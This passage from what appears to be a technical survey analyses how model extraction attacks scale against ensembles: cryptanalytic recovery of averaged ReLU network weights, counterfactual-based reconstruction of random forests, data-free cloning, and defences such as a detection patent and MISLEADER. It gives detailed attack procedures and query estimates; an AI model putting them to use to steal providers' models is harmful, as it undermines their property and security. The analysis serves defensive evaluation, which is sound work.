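Averaging *k* networks of the same size multiplies the number of unknown weights by exactly *k*. Five 784–128–1 networks have 502,400 weights, the same number as one 784–640–1 network. As Chen and colleagues count it, the secret key grows from 6.4 million bits for one network to 32 million for five.

Queries grow a little faster than *k* if the attacker finds neurons by chance. The number of random hits needed grows as *N* log *N*, so going from *N* to *kN* neurons multiplies it by

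$$k\left(1 + \frac{\log k}{\log N}\right) .$$

For *k* = 5 and *N* = 128 this is 6.7. An attacker can partly avoid the logarithm. In a network with one hidden layer, a random line through input space crosses each neuron's critical surface exactly once, provided no two neurons are multiples of each other. Searching the entire line therefore finds every neuron without repeats, though some crossings may lie very far out or very close together.

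Carlini and colleagues extracted a 784–32–1 network and a 784–128–1 network, which has the same form as an average of four of the smaller ones. The larger network took 4.9 times as many queries, between the 4 predicted by linear growth and the 5.6 predicted by the *N* log *N* formula. This is indirect evidence about ensembles, because the 128 neurons were trained together, whereas separately trained members may contain neurons that nearly duplicate one another.

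Carlini and colleagues needed about 3 million queries to extract one 784–128–1 network. The table below starts from that figure and applies the two formulas. Only the query count in the first row was measured.

| Members | Weights | Hidden neurons | Queries, linear growth | Queries, *N* log *N* growth | Sign combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,480 | 128 | 3 million | 3 million | 2¹²⁸ |
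| 5 | 502,400 | 640 | 15 million | 20 million | 2⁶⁴⁰ |
| 7 | 703,360 | 896 | 21 million | 29 million | 2⁸⁹⁶ |
| 10 | 1,004,800 | 1,280 | 30 million | 44 million | 2¹²⁸⁰ |

Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021) proved in *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* that an attacker can learn any such network with a number of queries and a running time that are polynomial in the number of neurons, the input dimension, the size of the weights and biases, and the inverse of the permitted error. The error is the average squared difference in output on normally distributed random inputs. Averaging *k* of these networks gives another one-hidden-layer ReLU network with *k* times the neurons, so the number of queries and the running time are polynomial in *k* too.

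The theorem also covers near-duplicate neurons, which separately trained members could well produce. Recovering each one exactly can take arbitrarily many queries. Chen, Klivans and Meka show that a much smaller network can replace a cluster of similar neurons, so the attacker only has to find representatives and fit a combination of them.

They also give an example that a defender might try to exploit. Three neurons with almost the same critical point can cancel everywhere except in an interval of width δ, where they produce a small bump. Finding the bump takes on the order of 1/δ queries, because the output is flat everywhere else. A defender could give one of these neurons to each of three members, but a bump that is hard to find affects very few inputs, so a copy without it is still nearly perfect.

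Averaging also weakens the signal from each neuron. Dividing by *k* makes the change of slope at a critical point *k* times smaller, but the average output stays about as large as one member's if the members broadly agree, so the rounding error stays the same. The attacker therefore loses log₂ *k* bits of precision, or 2.3 bits for five members. Any line also crosses *k* times as many critical points. If the attacker has to take steps *k* times shorter to avoid crossing a second one, the attack loses another 2.3 bits. By this derivation, the largest parameter error for a 784–128–1 network would rise from 2⁻²⁹·⁴ to somewhere between 2⁻²⁷ and 2⁻²⁵.

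When five members are averaged, a bend that changes the slope of one member by 6 changes the slope of the average by only 1.2. This doesn't hinder the attacker in 64-bit arithmetic, but it does if the service rounds its outputs to 16 bits, because the smaller bend is harder to detect under the same rounding.

### The signs, where ensembles once looked exponentially strong

The last column of the table shows why averaging could have seemed a powerful defence in 2020. That year's attack had to guess the signs of any layer wider than its input, and joining *k* layers of *d* neurons raises the number of sign combinations from 2^*d* to 2^(*kd*). With eight neurons per layer, one member has 256 combinations and five have about 1.1 trillion.

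Polynomial-time sign recovery removed this advantage. The neuron wiggle of Canales-Martínez and colleagues takes three queries at each of about 200 critical points per neuron, or 76,800 queries for 128 neurons and 384,000 for 640. Both are a small part of the total.

In the five-member example, the joined layer has 640 neurons, fewer than the input's 784 dimensions, so the attacker can find all the signs by solving just one system of linear equations, which takes 641 queries. Canales-Martínez and colleagues solved the system for a 784–128–1 network with random weights in about 7 seconds. The time grows with the cube of the system's size, so five members would take about 14 minutes.

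An attacker could have avoided most of the exponential growth even with the 2020 method, if the members had several layers. A second-layer neuron's critical surface bends where it crosses the surfaces of first-layer neurons in its own member, and goes straight through those of other members. By following the surface, the attacker learns which first-layer neurons belong together before knowing any of their signs. They can then guess one member's signs at a time and test each guess against that member's second-layer neurons. Five members with eight neurons per layer would then need 5 × 256 = 1,280 guesses instead of 1.1 trillion. This is a derivation, and it does not cover the last hidden layer, where all the members feed the same output. But Canales-Martínez and colleagues have a separate method that finds all of that layer's signs together.

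Searching each member separately may still help when the service returns only labels. *Normal Alignment* (2026) reports that sign recovery from labels can get enough signs wrong in deep layers to make the whole attack exponential again. In one of its examples, the attacker ranks 64 signs from most to least confident and the wrong one comes 20th, so the attacker has to search 2⁴⁵ combinations of the 45 signs from there down. In an average of five such members, the same kind of error in each would leave 225 doubtful signs, which have 2²²⁵ combinations if searched together but 5 × 2⁴⁵ if searched one member at a time.

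### Seven members: when the joined layer outgrows the input

Six members with 128 first-layer neurons each have a joined first layer of 768 neurons, just below the 784 inputs. A seventh member raises the total to 896, which exceeds the number of inputs, so the sign test that moves one neuron at a time no longer works. The quick linear-equation method also fails, because it has at most 784 independent equations for 896 unknowns.

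If the members have only one hidden layer, this hardly matters, because the method for the last hidden layer still applies and takes about 3,600 queries for 896 neurons. Deeper members are harder to extract, because the attacker can't remove the first layer without knowing its signs and so can't reach the second.

The attacker can still use the neuron wiggle, whose accuracy falls gradually as layers get wider. Canales-Martínez and colleagues used it to find every sign in the first two layers of a network with 100 inputs and three hidden layers of 200 neurons. The first layer of that network is twice as wide as its input, whereas 896 neurons is only 14% more than 784 inputs. The test conditions were favourable, though, because the weights were random and chosen so that each neuron was active half the time, and the signatures were already known. In similar networks with 256 neurons per layer,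 the wiggle took between 37 and 114 seconds per neuron, depending on the number of inputs. At those rates, 896 neurons would take 9 to 28 hours, or less if the attacker works on several at once.

The weights of the second layer become a problem only with more members. At each critical point, the attacker has to solve for the weights attached to the active half of the first layer. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* reports that this fails when a layer is much more than twice as wide as the one before it. It demonstrates the failure on a ReLU network with 10 inputs and two hidden layers of 30 neurons, and reports no known way around it. With twelve members, the attacker would have to solve for about 768 unknown weights, slightly fewer than the 784 inputs. A thirteenth member would raise that to about 832, more than the number of inputs.

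These limits assume that the attacker treats the joined network as an ordinary one. But a second-layer neuron gets input from only one member, so about 64 of its weights matter at any critical point, however many members there are. Once the attacker knows which first-layer neurons belong to the same member, they can leave the rest out of the equations. The 784 inputs are then more than enough, and the limit at thirteen members no longer applies.

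The difference is larger in deep layers. Liu and colleagues found that in the fourth layer of a network with eight neurons per layer, the original attack had enough independent equations at only about 6% of critical points. If an attacker on five such members requires a unique solution for all the members' weights together, all five must have enough equations at the same input. If this happens independently for each member, it happens at 0.06⁵ of critical points, or about one in 1.3 million. An attacker who uses the zero blocks needs enough equations only from the target neuron's own member, so the share stays at 6%. Liu and colleagues raised the usable share to at least 90% in a single network by combining the partial solutions from pairs of critical points, and their method should do the same within each block.

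The zeros can also break an attack that ignores them. Carlini and colleagues group partial signatures by counting matching entries, and about seven matches are enough for a network with 784 inputs. In an ensemble, two different neurons of the same member both have zero weights from every other member, so this rule, taken literally, would merge them. A defender who tried only the published code might see it fail and conclude that the ensemble is secure. An attacker can fix the problem by comparing only nonzero entries, which is how Liu and colleagues describe the step.

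Averaging could also worsen a problem with deeper networks. In networks with 784 inputs and two hidden layers, *Delving* found that the step that refines the precision of recovered weights fails for some neurons, which prevents the recovery of deeper layers. The same failure occurred in large ReLU networks, and its cause is unknown. More members mean more neurons and more chances for such a failure. If the step failed for one neuron in a thousand, it would work for all 128 neurons of a layer 88% of the time, but for all 640 neurons of five members only 53% of the time. The blocks keep an error in one member's first layer from affecting the equations for the others. The attacker could still recover four members' weights in full, but would not have a correct copy of the average.

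### Averaging probabilities instead of raw outputs

Many services convert raw outputs to probabilities with a function called softmax. For a single network, the attacker can undo this by taking logarithms. *Delving* used this method to recover a handwritten-digit classifier from the ten probabilities it returned, with about 900,000 queries.

If an ensemble averages its members' raw outputs and then applies softmax, the identity that turns the ensemble into one ReLU network still applies. It doesn't apply if each member applies softmax first and the service averages the probabilities, because the raw output recovered from that average is no longer piecewise linear. For example, suppose there are two classes, and two members have raw outputs of 0 and 4 in favour of the first. Their probabilities for that class are 0.500 and 0.982, with a mean of 0.741. Converting that mean back gives a raw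 output of 1.05, whereas the mean of the raw outputs is 2.

The bends survive, however. Canales-Martínez and colleagues note that the abrupt changes at critical points remain visible through softmax, because it is a smooth function. The signatures survive too, as a short derivation shows for two classes and members with one hidden layer. Let member *j* give the first class a probability of $p_j$, and let one of its neurons have incoming weights *a* and outgoing weight *v*. Where this neuron switches on, the slopes of the averaged probability change by

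$$\frac{1}{k}\, p_j (1 - p_j)\, v\, a .$$

This is a multiple of *a*, so the ratios between its entries still give the neuron's signature.

This does make the attack harder. The output now curves between critical points, so the attacker can no longer infer from a difference in slope between two places that a neuron switched, and has to take smaller steps to separate a sharp bend from a gentle curve. The factor $p_j(1 - p_j)$ can also be very small. It is 0.25 when the member's probability is 0.5 but about 0.00005 when its raw output is 10, a loss of about 12 bits. The attacker would therefore look for critical points where the member's probability is close to 0.5.

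When the ensemble averages probabilities, the attacker must also know which member each neuron belongs to, since the members' raw outputs now pass through softmax separately. The attacker can use the same formula to find out, by measuring both changes of slope at inputs where two neurons are both critical. If the neurons are in the same member, the factor $p_j(1 - p_j)$ cancels out of the ratio of the two changes, so the ratio is the same at every such input, whereas it varies if they are in different members. With 640 neurons and five members, comparing each neuron with one representative of each member takes at most 3,200 comparisons. The attacker can then numerically fit the ten remaining unknowns, a scale and an output bias for each member. Nobody appears to have tried this, and the loss of precision may make it much harder than one would expect from these counts.

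If such a service returns only labels, its decision boundary is also curved. Attacks that rely on flat pieces of boundary would then have to work at a scale small enough that the boundary is nearly flat.

### Members that share layers

To save computation, all members can share the same first layers, called the trunk, and differ only in their later layers, called heads. The attacker then has to recover the trunk only once.

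An ensemble member with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 128 neurons has 116,864 weights, so five separate members have 584,320. If the five share the first layer, which contains 100,352 of each member's weights, the total falls to 182,912. The attacker then faces about 1.6 times as many unknowns as for a single network, instead of five times.

The joined network's shape is less convenient for the attacker, though. All the heads read from the same 128 trunk neurons, of which about 64 are active at any input, so the attacker can change the inputs of the 640 second-layer neurons in only about 64 independent directions. With two-layer members, the second layer is also the last hidden layer, and the method for that layer still finds the signs. With deeper heads, the attacker would depend on the neuron wiggle, which Canales-Martínez and colleagues warn may fail when a hidden layer is much wider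 than the narrowest layer before it. By a rough derivation, five times as many neurons in the same 64 directions produce √5 times as much noise, so the attacker would need about five times as many critical points per neuron.

Recovering the third layer could also stall, because the zero blocks are harder to detect when there are about 320 active weights and only 64 directions. A narrow trunk with many deep heads may therefore resist today's methods better than its number of weights suggests. That resistance would come from the narrow trunk, so a single network with a narrow early layer would resist about as well.

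### What the defender pays

Five separate members need five training runs, five times the memory and five times the computation for every answer. The attacker needs five to seven times as many queries. Some of the attacker's computation grows faster. Comparing all pairs of signatures takes 25 times as long, and solving the largest equations takes 125 times as long. But these steps take only seconds or minutes for a single model. The attacker also runs them only once, while the defender has to do the extra computation for every answer as long as the service runs.

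Adding members to an averaged ensemble increases the defender's work and the attacker's at nearly the same rate. With a cipher, by contrast, lengthening the key by one bit doubles the work of guessing it while adding almost no work for the user.

Fees can help the provider somewhat. Suppose it charges $1 per thousand queries for one network and $5 for an ensemble of five, to cover the extra computation. The attacker's bill rises from about $3,000 to at least $75,000, because each query is five times the price and the attack needs at least five times as many. Honest customers also pay five times as much per query. A daily limit on queries also hinders the attacker, without raising the price. At 100,000 queries a day, extracting one network takes 30 days and extracting five members takes 150 to 200, unless the attacker opens several accounts. Chen, Klivans and Meka suggest that proofs of how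 many queries an attacker needs could help providers set such limits.

Other defences take less computation because they don't require the provider to run *k* models. Carlini and colleagues named three that would stop their 2020 attack: detecting it in progress, adding noise to the computation, and returning only labels. Later attacks have made progress against the last of these.

A provider can also get more neurons without an ensemble. A single 784–640–1 network has as many weights as five 784–128–1 members, takes the same compute to run and needs only one training run. The ensemble compares less well when its members are deeper. Five members with 128 neurons per layer have 81,920 weights between their first and second hidden layers, while an ordinary network of the same total width has 409,600, all of them unknown to the attacker. That network would take more compute to run, but it has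 no zero blocks to exploit. Providers usually prefer an ensemble for its accuracy, and one that already runs an ensemble for that reason gets the fivefold increase in the attacker's queries at no extra cost.

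## Voting and random forests: when the combined decision is simpler than its parts

An attacker can learn less about each member of a voting ensemble than about each member of an averaged one. If the service returns only the winning class, the attacker can observe only the boundary where that class changes. The attacker can't recover any part of a member that never affects this boundary, but doesn't need it to copy the service.

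The evidence comes mostly from random forests, which are sets of decision trees trained on random samples of the same data. Each chain of questions in a tree ends in a leaf that holds a class, and the questions and leaves together are the tree's nodes.

### What a vote hides

Let three trees decide on loans from an applicant's income $x_1$ and savings $x_2$, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

- Tree A approves if $x_1 > 0.7$.
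- Tree B approves if $x_2 > 0.4$.
- Tree C approves if $x_1 > 0.9$ and $x_2 > 0.6$.

C approves only when A and B both approve, so it refuses whenever they disagree. The forest therefore approves exactly when $x_1 > 0.7$ and $x_2 > 0.4$. An attacker who sees only the decisions can't find C's thresholds, or even distinguish C from a tree that refuses everyone. If the service also reported the share of trees in favour, that share would rise from two thirds to one at C's thresholds, revealing them.

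Tree A is also partly hidden. Its threshold matters only for applicants with savings above 0.4, because B and C both refuse everyone else. With two classes and an odd number of members, a member can change the result only where the others are evenly split. In an ensemble of five, the other four would split two against two on 37.5% of inputs if each picked a class by tossing a coin, but on only 4.9% if they all favored one class, each independently picking it 90% of the time.

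In *Free Lunch in the Forest*, Emine, Forel and colleagues (2024) measured how many trees an ensemble can lose without any change in its decisions. Their algorithm removes trees, adjusts the voting weights of the rest, and checks that the decision stays the same for every possible input. On COMPAS, a data set of US criminal defendants used to predict reoffending, they trained ensembles of 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 one-question trees with AdaBoost, which gives each tree its own voting weight. Ensembles of all five sizes shrank to 13 trees. On another data set, House-16H, 151 of 1,000 trees remained.

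In random forests, the share of trees that remained depended heavily on their depth. It averaged 20% for 200 one-question trees and 59% for trees up to three questions deep. A removed tree may have influenced the original vote, since the new weights can make up for its absence. But the small and large ensembles give identical answers, so an attacker who sees only classes can copy the large one by building the small one.

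### Rewriting a forest as one tree

A single tree can replace the whole forest, as Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020) prove by construction in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*. They start with the first tree, attach a copy of the second to each of its leaves, then attach a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on. Each final leaf determines every original tree's prediction, so it can store the winner of the vote. The new tree's depth is at most the sum of the original trees' depths.

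This construction usually produces many unnecessary questions. In the loan example, the smallest equivalent tree asks whether $x_1 > 0.7$ and, if so, whether $x_2 > 0.4$. It has three leaves, while trees A, B and C have seven between them. Finding the smallest tree is NP-hard in general, but Vidal and colleagues managed it for forests of ten trees, each at most three questions deep. Their averages over ten training runs were:

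| Data set | Leaves in the forest | Leaves in the smallest equivalent tree |
|---|---|---|
| HTRU2 (pulsars) | 43 | 12 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 47 | 37 |
| FICO (credit) | 47 | 39 |
| Pima (diabetes) | 54 | 170 |
| Seeds (wheat) | 56 | 215 |
| Breast cancer | 61 | 890 |

The combined decision was simpler than its parts on three data sets and more complex on the other three. Much of the extra complexity concerns inputs that rarely or never occur. When Vidal and colleagues minimised depth instead of the number of leaves, the breast-cancer tree had 2,279 leaves. Removing the branches that no training example reached left 36 leaves, and accuracy fell only from 95.3% to 94.6%. An attacker who cares only about realistic inputs can therefore omit most of the branches needed for exact equivalence.

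### The Tree Reconstruction Attack

In 2016, *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* showed how to copy a single decision tree exactly. The attack used the confidence value returned with each class to identify the leaf, since this value often differed from leaf to leaf. By changing one feature at a time and noting when the leaf changed, the attack recovered the tree's tests. It copied a 26-leaf tree on the commercial service BigML in 1,150 queries. The method doesn't apply to a forest, whose output depends on one leaf from every tree.

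Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, attack forests through a different kind of answer. Some services explain a decision by giving a similar input that would have received a different one, known as a counterfactual explanation. For example, a refused applicant might learn what income would have been enough. The attack assumes an oracle that always finds the nearest such input. Given a model *f*, an input *x* and a region *E* of the input space, the oracle solves

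$$\min_{x' \in E} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \neq f(x),$$

where *d* measures distance. It returns the solution *x*′, or reports that *E* contains no input of a different class.

The Tree Reconstruction Attack starts with the entire input space as one region and queries its centre. If the oracle returns a counterfactual, the attacker cuts the region at the new value of each feature that changed, then treats the pieces in the same way. If there is no counterfactual, the whole region has one class and becomes a leaf. On the loan forest, this takes five queries:

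| Region | Centre | Decision | Nearest different input | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| everything | (0.5, 0.5) | refuse | (0.7, 0.5) | cut at $x_1 = 0.7$ |
| $x_1 \le 0.7$ | (0.35, 0.5) | refuse | none | leaf: refuse |
| $x_1 > 0.7$ | (0.85, 0.5) | approve | (0.85, 0.4) | cut at $x_2 = 0.4$ |
| $x_1 > 0.7$, $x_2 \le 0.4$ | (0.85, 0.2) | refuse | none | leaf: refuse |
| $x_1 > 0.7$, $x_2 > 0.4$ | (0.85, 0.7) | approve | none | leaf: approve |

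(The first counterfactual is really a hair above 0.7, since an income of exactly 0.7 is not enough.)

The attack ends only when the oracle has confirmed that every region contains a single class, so the copy is functionally equivalent to the target at every possible input. Most attacks can only estimate the copy's fidelity from a sample of inputs.

The attacker recovers the function the forest computes but not its individual trees. The copy of the loan forest is one tree with two questions, and any other forest with the same decisions would have produced the same copy. Not having the original trees matters little to an attacker who wants a free loan classifier, but it could matter to one who wants to search those trees for traces of private training data.

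### Twenty times the trees, less than twice the queries

Khouna and colleagues also made the only known direct measurement of how extraction cost changes with the size of an ensemble. They trained random forests on COMPAS and ran the attack until it had an exact copy. These are averages over five runs:

| Trees | Nodes in the forest | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 487 | 74 |
| 25 | 4,569 | 139 |
| 50 | 9,151 | 148 |
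| 75 | 5,691 | 95 |
| 100 | 6,855 | 130 |

Going from 5 trees to 100 raised the number of queries by a factor of 1.8. If the number of queries had grown in proportion to the number of members, as the derivation for averaged networks suggests, it would have risen by a factor of 20. The researchers fitted a curve in which queries grow as the number of nodes to the power 0.38, so a forest with ten times the nodes would take about 2.4 times the queries.

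They attribute this to redundancy in large forests, which lets a much smaller tree represent the same decisions. If each cut follows one feature, the attack uses one query per node of the tree it builds, as in the loan example. The 130 queries for 100 trees therefore suggest a copy with about 130 nodes, compared with 6,855 in the forest. The number of queries depends on the complexity of the combined decision, which the extra trees barely increased.

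These forests may not have used voting in the strict sense. The researchers used the scikit-learn software library, which by default averages the trees' class proportions and picks the class with the highest average. This makes no difference to the attacker, who sees only the combined boundary either way.

### How far the measurement carries

The forest experiments used only COMPAS, which in this version has three yes-or-no features and two that take a limited number of ordered values. If those two had ten values each, there would be only 800 possible inputs. Once a forest contains every useful split of such a small space, further trees can only repeat those splits. An attacker wouldn't even need counterfactuals, because they could query the class of all 800 inputs.

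On data with more features, Khouna and colleagues attacked only single trees. Their method usually needed far fewer queries than the 2016 attack, but its advantage shrank for large trees on the two data sets with the most features (41 and 43). They also pruned the target trees, which removes branches that add little accuracy. A forest of unpruned trees would probably have a more irregular boundary, which would take more queries to copy.

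The oracle gives much more information than a class label. An attacker with only labels can find a threshold by repeatedly halving an interval, which takes about ten queries for a precision of 0.001. But labels can't replace the oracle's answer "none", because if a feature is continuous, no finite number of labels proves that a region has no small pocket of another class. The attack also needs a service that returns the exact nearest counterfactual and searches only the region the attacker chooses.

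Even with this oracle, the worst case is severe. If the forest has $s_i$ different thresholds on feature *i*, the bound that Khouna and colleagues prove simplifies to

$$2\prod_{i=1}^{m}(s_i + 1) - 1$$

queries for *m* features. With three thresholds per feature, this is 2,047 queries for five features but about 2.2 trillion for twenty. The bound also shows how extra members could help the defender. If doubling the number of trees doubled the number of thresholds on each of five features, the worst case would grow by a factor of up to 32. The cost can come close to this when the class alternates from one small box to the next, like the colours of a chessboard.

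The breast-cancer forest lies between COMPAS and this extreme. The forest has only 61 leaves, but its smallest equivalent tree has 890, and the attack needs at least one query for each of those 890 leaves.

*On the Trade-off between the Number of Nodes* (Akutsu, Melkman and Takasu, 2024) considers a vote among trees that each ask one yes-or-no question about a different feature. It cites a proof that the number of nodes a single tree needs to reproduce this vote grows exponentially with the number of features. For 21 such trees, a direct count gives 705,432 leaves in the single tree, so the Tree Reconstruction Attack would need at least that many queries.

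An attacker who knew how this forest was built would need at most 43 queries that return only labels. They set all 21 features to "no", then switch them to "yes" one at a time until the result changes. It must change at some point, because switching every feature would reverse every tree's vote. The vote then stands at 11 to 10, and the attacker flips each feature separately. The result changes only if that feature's tree was on the winning side, so these flips reveal all 21 trees. The exponential effort comes from writing the forest as a single tree, which an adaptive attacker doesn't need to do.

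### A vote of neural networks

No known experiment has extracted the weights of neural networks that vote. The same reasoning suggests that an attacker would follow the decision boundary and look for bends, as in the hard-label attacks on single networks. Cutting the input space into boxes wouldn't give an exact copy, because a network's decision boundary is generally slanted.

With two classes and an odd number of members, the vote changes only where one member changes its answer and the others are evenly split. Each part of the vote's boundary is therefore part of a single member's boundary. For ReLU networks, that boundary is made of flat pieces, which the hard-label attacks require. The attacker measures one member at a time, so adding members doesn't weaken the signal from each neuron the way it does under averaging.

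Voting introduces a new kind of bend in the decision boundary. Suppose member 3 votes "yes" near a point where the boundaries of members 1 and 2 cross. The ensemble then answers "yes" if either member 1 or member 2 does, so its boundary follows member 1's up to the crossing and member 2's beyond it. An attacker using a method designed for single networks would mistake this corner for a neuron's critical point. But these corners generally don't lie on one flat surface, as a first-layer neuron's critical points do, so the attacker could discard them by keeping only signatures that recur, as in the attacks on single networks.

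A neuron would take longer to find if it bends its member's boundary mostly where the other members outvote it, because few of those bends are visible in the vote. If none are visible, a copy of the vote doesn't need to reproduce them. The attacker also doesn't have to find the relative scale of the members' outputs, since each recovered member contributes only a label.

The savings seen on COMPAS probably wouldn't carry over to exact copies of such an ensemble. Trees trained on the same few feature values often contain identical splits, whereas separately trained networks almost never have identical boundaries. If each member contributed a similar share of the visible boundary, the number of queries would grow roughly in proportion to the number of members, with extra queries needed for neurons whose bends are rarely visible.

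## Training one clone of the whole ensemble

An attacker who only wants a working classifier can train a clone on the ensemble's answers without finding any of its neurons. The clone won't match the ensemble on every input, but it may come close on the inputs customers care about. Researchers usually judge such a clone by its accuracy on ordinary test inputs.

### Two ways to train a clone

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) described a simple procedure in *Knockoff Nets*. The attacker gathers pictures, submits them to the service, and stores each picture with the probabilities it receives. The attacker then chooses a design for a network and trains the network to give the same probabilities for the same pictures. The pictures don't have to resemble the target's training data. Orekondy and colleagues reported that a reasonable copy of an image-analysis service could cost as little as $30.

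On harder tasks, though, the clone's accuracy depends heavily on the pictures used to query the model. Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, cloned a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.5% accuracy. The clone reached 93.5% when they used CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs sorted into 100 classes, but at most 66.6% with photographs of house numbers and 37.2% with handwritten digits. A classifier for house numbers was much easier to clone, and even random noise produced a clone with over 84% accuracy.

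For attackers without suitable pictures, Truong and colleagues developed a method that makes its own. It trains a second network, the generator, alongside the clone:

1. The generator turns random numbers into pictures.
2. The attacker queries the service with them and adjusts the generator so that the clone and the service disagree more.
3. The attacker queries a fresh batch of generated pictures and adjusts the clone so that the two disagree less.
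4. The attacker repeats these steps until the query budget runs out.

In step 2, the attacker needs to know how the service's answer would change if a picture changed slightly, and estimates this by querying slightly altered copies of the picture. The clone of a house-number classifier reached 99% of its target's accuracy with 2 million queries, and the clone of a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 92% with 20 million.

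This method works only if the service returns probabilities. When it returns only labels, an attacker can use DFMS-HL, which doesn't rely on estimating the target's slopes. DFMS-HL trains its generator to produce pictures that resemble a synthetic data set of random shapes on coloured backgrounds, and that the clone sorts evenly among the classes. *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023) notes that using this data set means the attack isn't strictly data-free.

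### Why the number of members need not matter

There is little reason to expect that adding members to an averaged ensemble makes it harder to clone. In the earlier example with a cat, a dog and a fox, the attacker would record one picture and three numbers (0.33, 0.55 and 0.12), whether the service averaged three members or 300. Georgia Tech said when it announced EDM that the number of models "can be scaled up to improve security", but EDM selects among its models instead of averaging them.

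The data-free attack doesn't depend on the target's size either. *MAZE* (2020), which describes a similar attack, explains that the number of queries needed to estimate slopes grows with the number of quantities the attacker is adjusting. To save queries, the attacker estimates slopes only for the picture, which has 3,072 values in CIFAR-10, and calculates the effect on the generator without further queries. The target's parameters don't enter this calculation.

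A standard statistical bound leads to the same conclusion. Suppose the attacker chooses among *M* possible clones, draws *n* queries independently from one source, and scores each clone's error on a query between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every clone's average error on the *n* queries is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its average error on new inputs from the same source. The bound holds for any fixed target, and *k* doesn't appear in it. What *k* could change is how well the best available clone fits, if the combined function were harder to imitate than a single member's.

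For members trained the same way on the same data, averaging probably has the opposite effect, because it cancels the members' individual quirks. As *k* grows, the function the attacker has to learn varies less from one ensemble to another. Suppose the probability of "dog" for some picture has a standard deviation of 0.10 across members. The mean of five members then has a standard deviation of about 0.045 across ensembles, and the mean of 100 members has a standard deviation of 0.01.

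Engineers already rely on this when they speed up an ensemble by distillation, which means training one small network, the student, on the ensemble's outputs. *Cosine Model Watermarking Against Ensemble Distillation* (2022) describes this as a well-demonstrated and highly effective way to compress several large models into one small one. A cloning attacker does much the same, usually without the original training data. If the attack works, the attacker runs only one network, while the provider still runs all *k*.

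An ensemble's higher accuracy may help the attacker. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) found that clones learn a target's correct answers much more reliably than its mistakes. In one test, the clone reproduced 98.4% of the correct answers and 21.1% of the mistakes. The target was 93.6% accurate, so the clone's fidelity was 93.5%. If an ensemble raised the target's accuracy to 95% and the other two rates stayed the same, fidelity would rise by about 1.1 percentage points.

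Kariyappa and colleagues, who designed EDM, also consider averaging a weakness. They write that an attacker who obtained the members' average prediction would have a continuous target, which "allows for more effective model stealing".

These arguments don't prove that every averaged ensemble is as easy to clone as a single network, since a provider can train the members to make cloning difficult. No known published experiment has tested the effect of ensemble size directly by cloning ensembles of, say, one, three, ten and thirty members with everything else held fixed.

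### An ensemble as an alarm

According to US patent 11636380, *Method for protecting a machine learning model against extraction using an ensemble* (2023), using several additional models protects a trained model from extraction or cloning without much effect on normal use. But the system normally gives users the output of one main model rather than the ensemble's answer, and uses the additional models to detect suspicious queries.

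The provider trains the additional models to agree with the main model on normal inputs and to differ from it on out-of-distribution inputs. A component called the distinguisher takes the input, the main model's output and the additional models' combined output. The system returns a pseudo-random answer if the input is out-of-distribution and the main model treats it as normal but the additional models don't. It smooths these answers because large differences between consecutive ones might alert the attacker.

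The patent contains no experiments. Its protection depends on the attacker sending unusual inputs, because an attacker with realistic pictures gets the main model's true answers and can clone that one model. The alarm could be more of an obstacle to cryptanalytic extraction, which often queries meaningless inputs. But the attacker would probably notice the false answers. For example, one version divides the input space into intervals and gives each its own random output, so the slope inside an interval would be zero in every direction, which is rare in a real network.

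### MISLEADER

In *MISLEADER*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues try to train models that are accurate but hard to imitate. Their defence gives every user the ensemble's answer and doesn't try to detect attackers. They argue that modern attackers may have data as broad as the provider's, so an attacker's queries need not look unusual.

The provider starts with an ordinary trained network $f_t$ and trains a replacement *d* against a simulated attacker's clone $f_s$:

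$$\min_{d}\;\max_{f_s}\;\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_t(x),d(x)\big)\;-\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \tilde P}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_s(x),d(x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures disagreement. The first term is the replacement's disagreement with the original network on training pictures *P*, which the provider wants to keep small. In practice this term also includes the replacement's error on the true labels. The second term is the clone's disagreement with the replacement on simulated attacker queries $\tilde P$, which the simulated attacker tries to reduce and the provider tries to increase. The constant λ, which Cheng and colleagues tuned between 0.001 and 0.1, sets how much accuracy the provider will risk for protection.

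The provider doesn't know what a real attacker will send, so it simulates queries using training pictures with random crops, flips, distortions and colour changes. For each batch, the simulated clone trains for several steps to match the replacement's answers. The replacement then trains for one step to stay close to the original network while moving away from the clone.

Cheng and colleagues trained three replacements this way, each with a different standard image classifier design: ResNet18, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet121. The service averages their probabilities. For honest users, accuracy rose slightly, from 94.9% to 95.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.7% to 78.2% on CIFAR-100.

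They then ran data-free attacks. They allowed attacks that used probabilities 20 million queries on CIFAR-10 and 200 million on CIFAR-100, and attacks that used labels 8 million on CIFAR-10 and 10 million on CIFAR-100. The table gives the clone's accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. The last column shows the most effective of the other defences they tested, all built on a single network.

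| Data set and answers | Clone's design | No defence | MISLEADER | Best other defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, probabilities | ResNet | 87.4 | 40.7 | 46.6 |
| | MobileNet | 75.2 | 39.8 | 40.3 |
| | DenseNet | 73.9 | 31.7 | 47.2 |
| CIFAR-10, labels | ResNet | 84.7 | 71.0 | 73.9 |
| | MobileNet | 79.3 | 67.5 | 71.2 |
| | DenseNet | 68.9 | 60.4 | 61.0 |
| CIFAR-100, probabilities | ResNet | 58.7 | 15.3 | 18.0 |
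| | MobileNet | 28.4 | 7.7 | 10.1 |
| | DenseNet | 27.3 | 4.9 | 6.3 |
| CIFAR-100, labels | ResNet | 72.6 | 55.8 | 53.0 |
| | MobileNet | 62.7 | 46.0 | 48.4 |
| | DenseNet | 63.6 | 45.8 | 49.7 |

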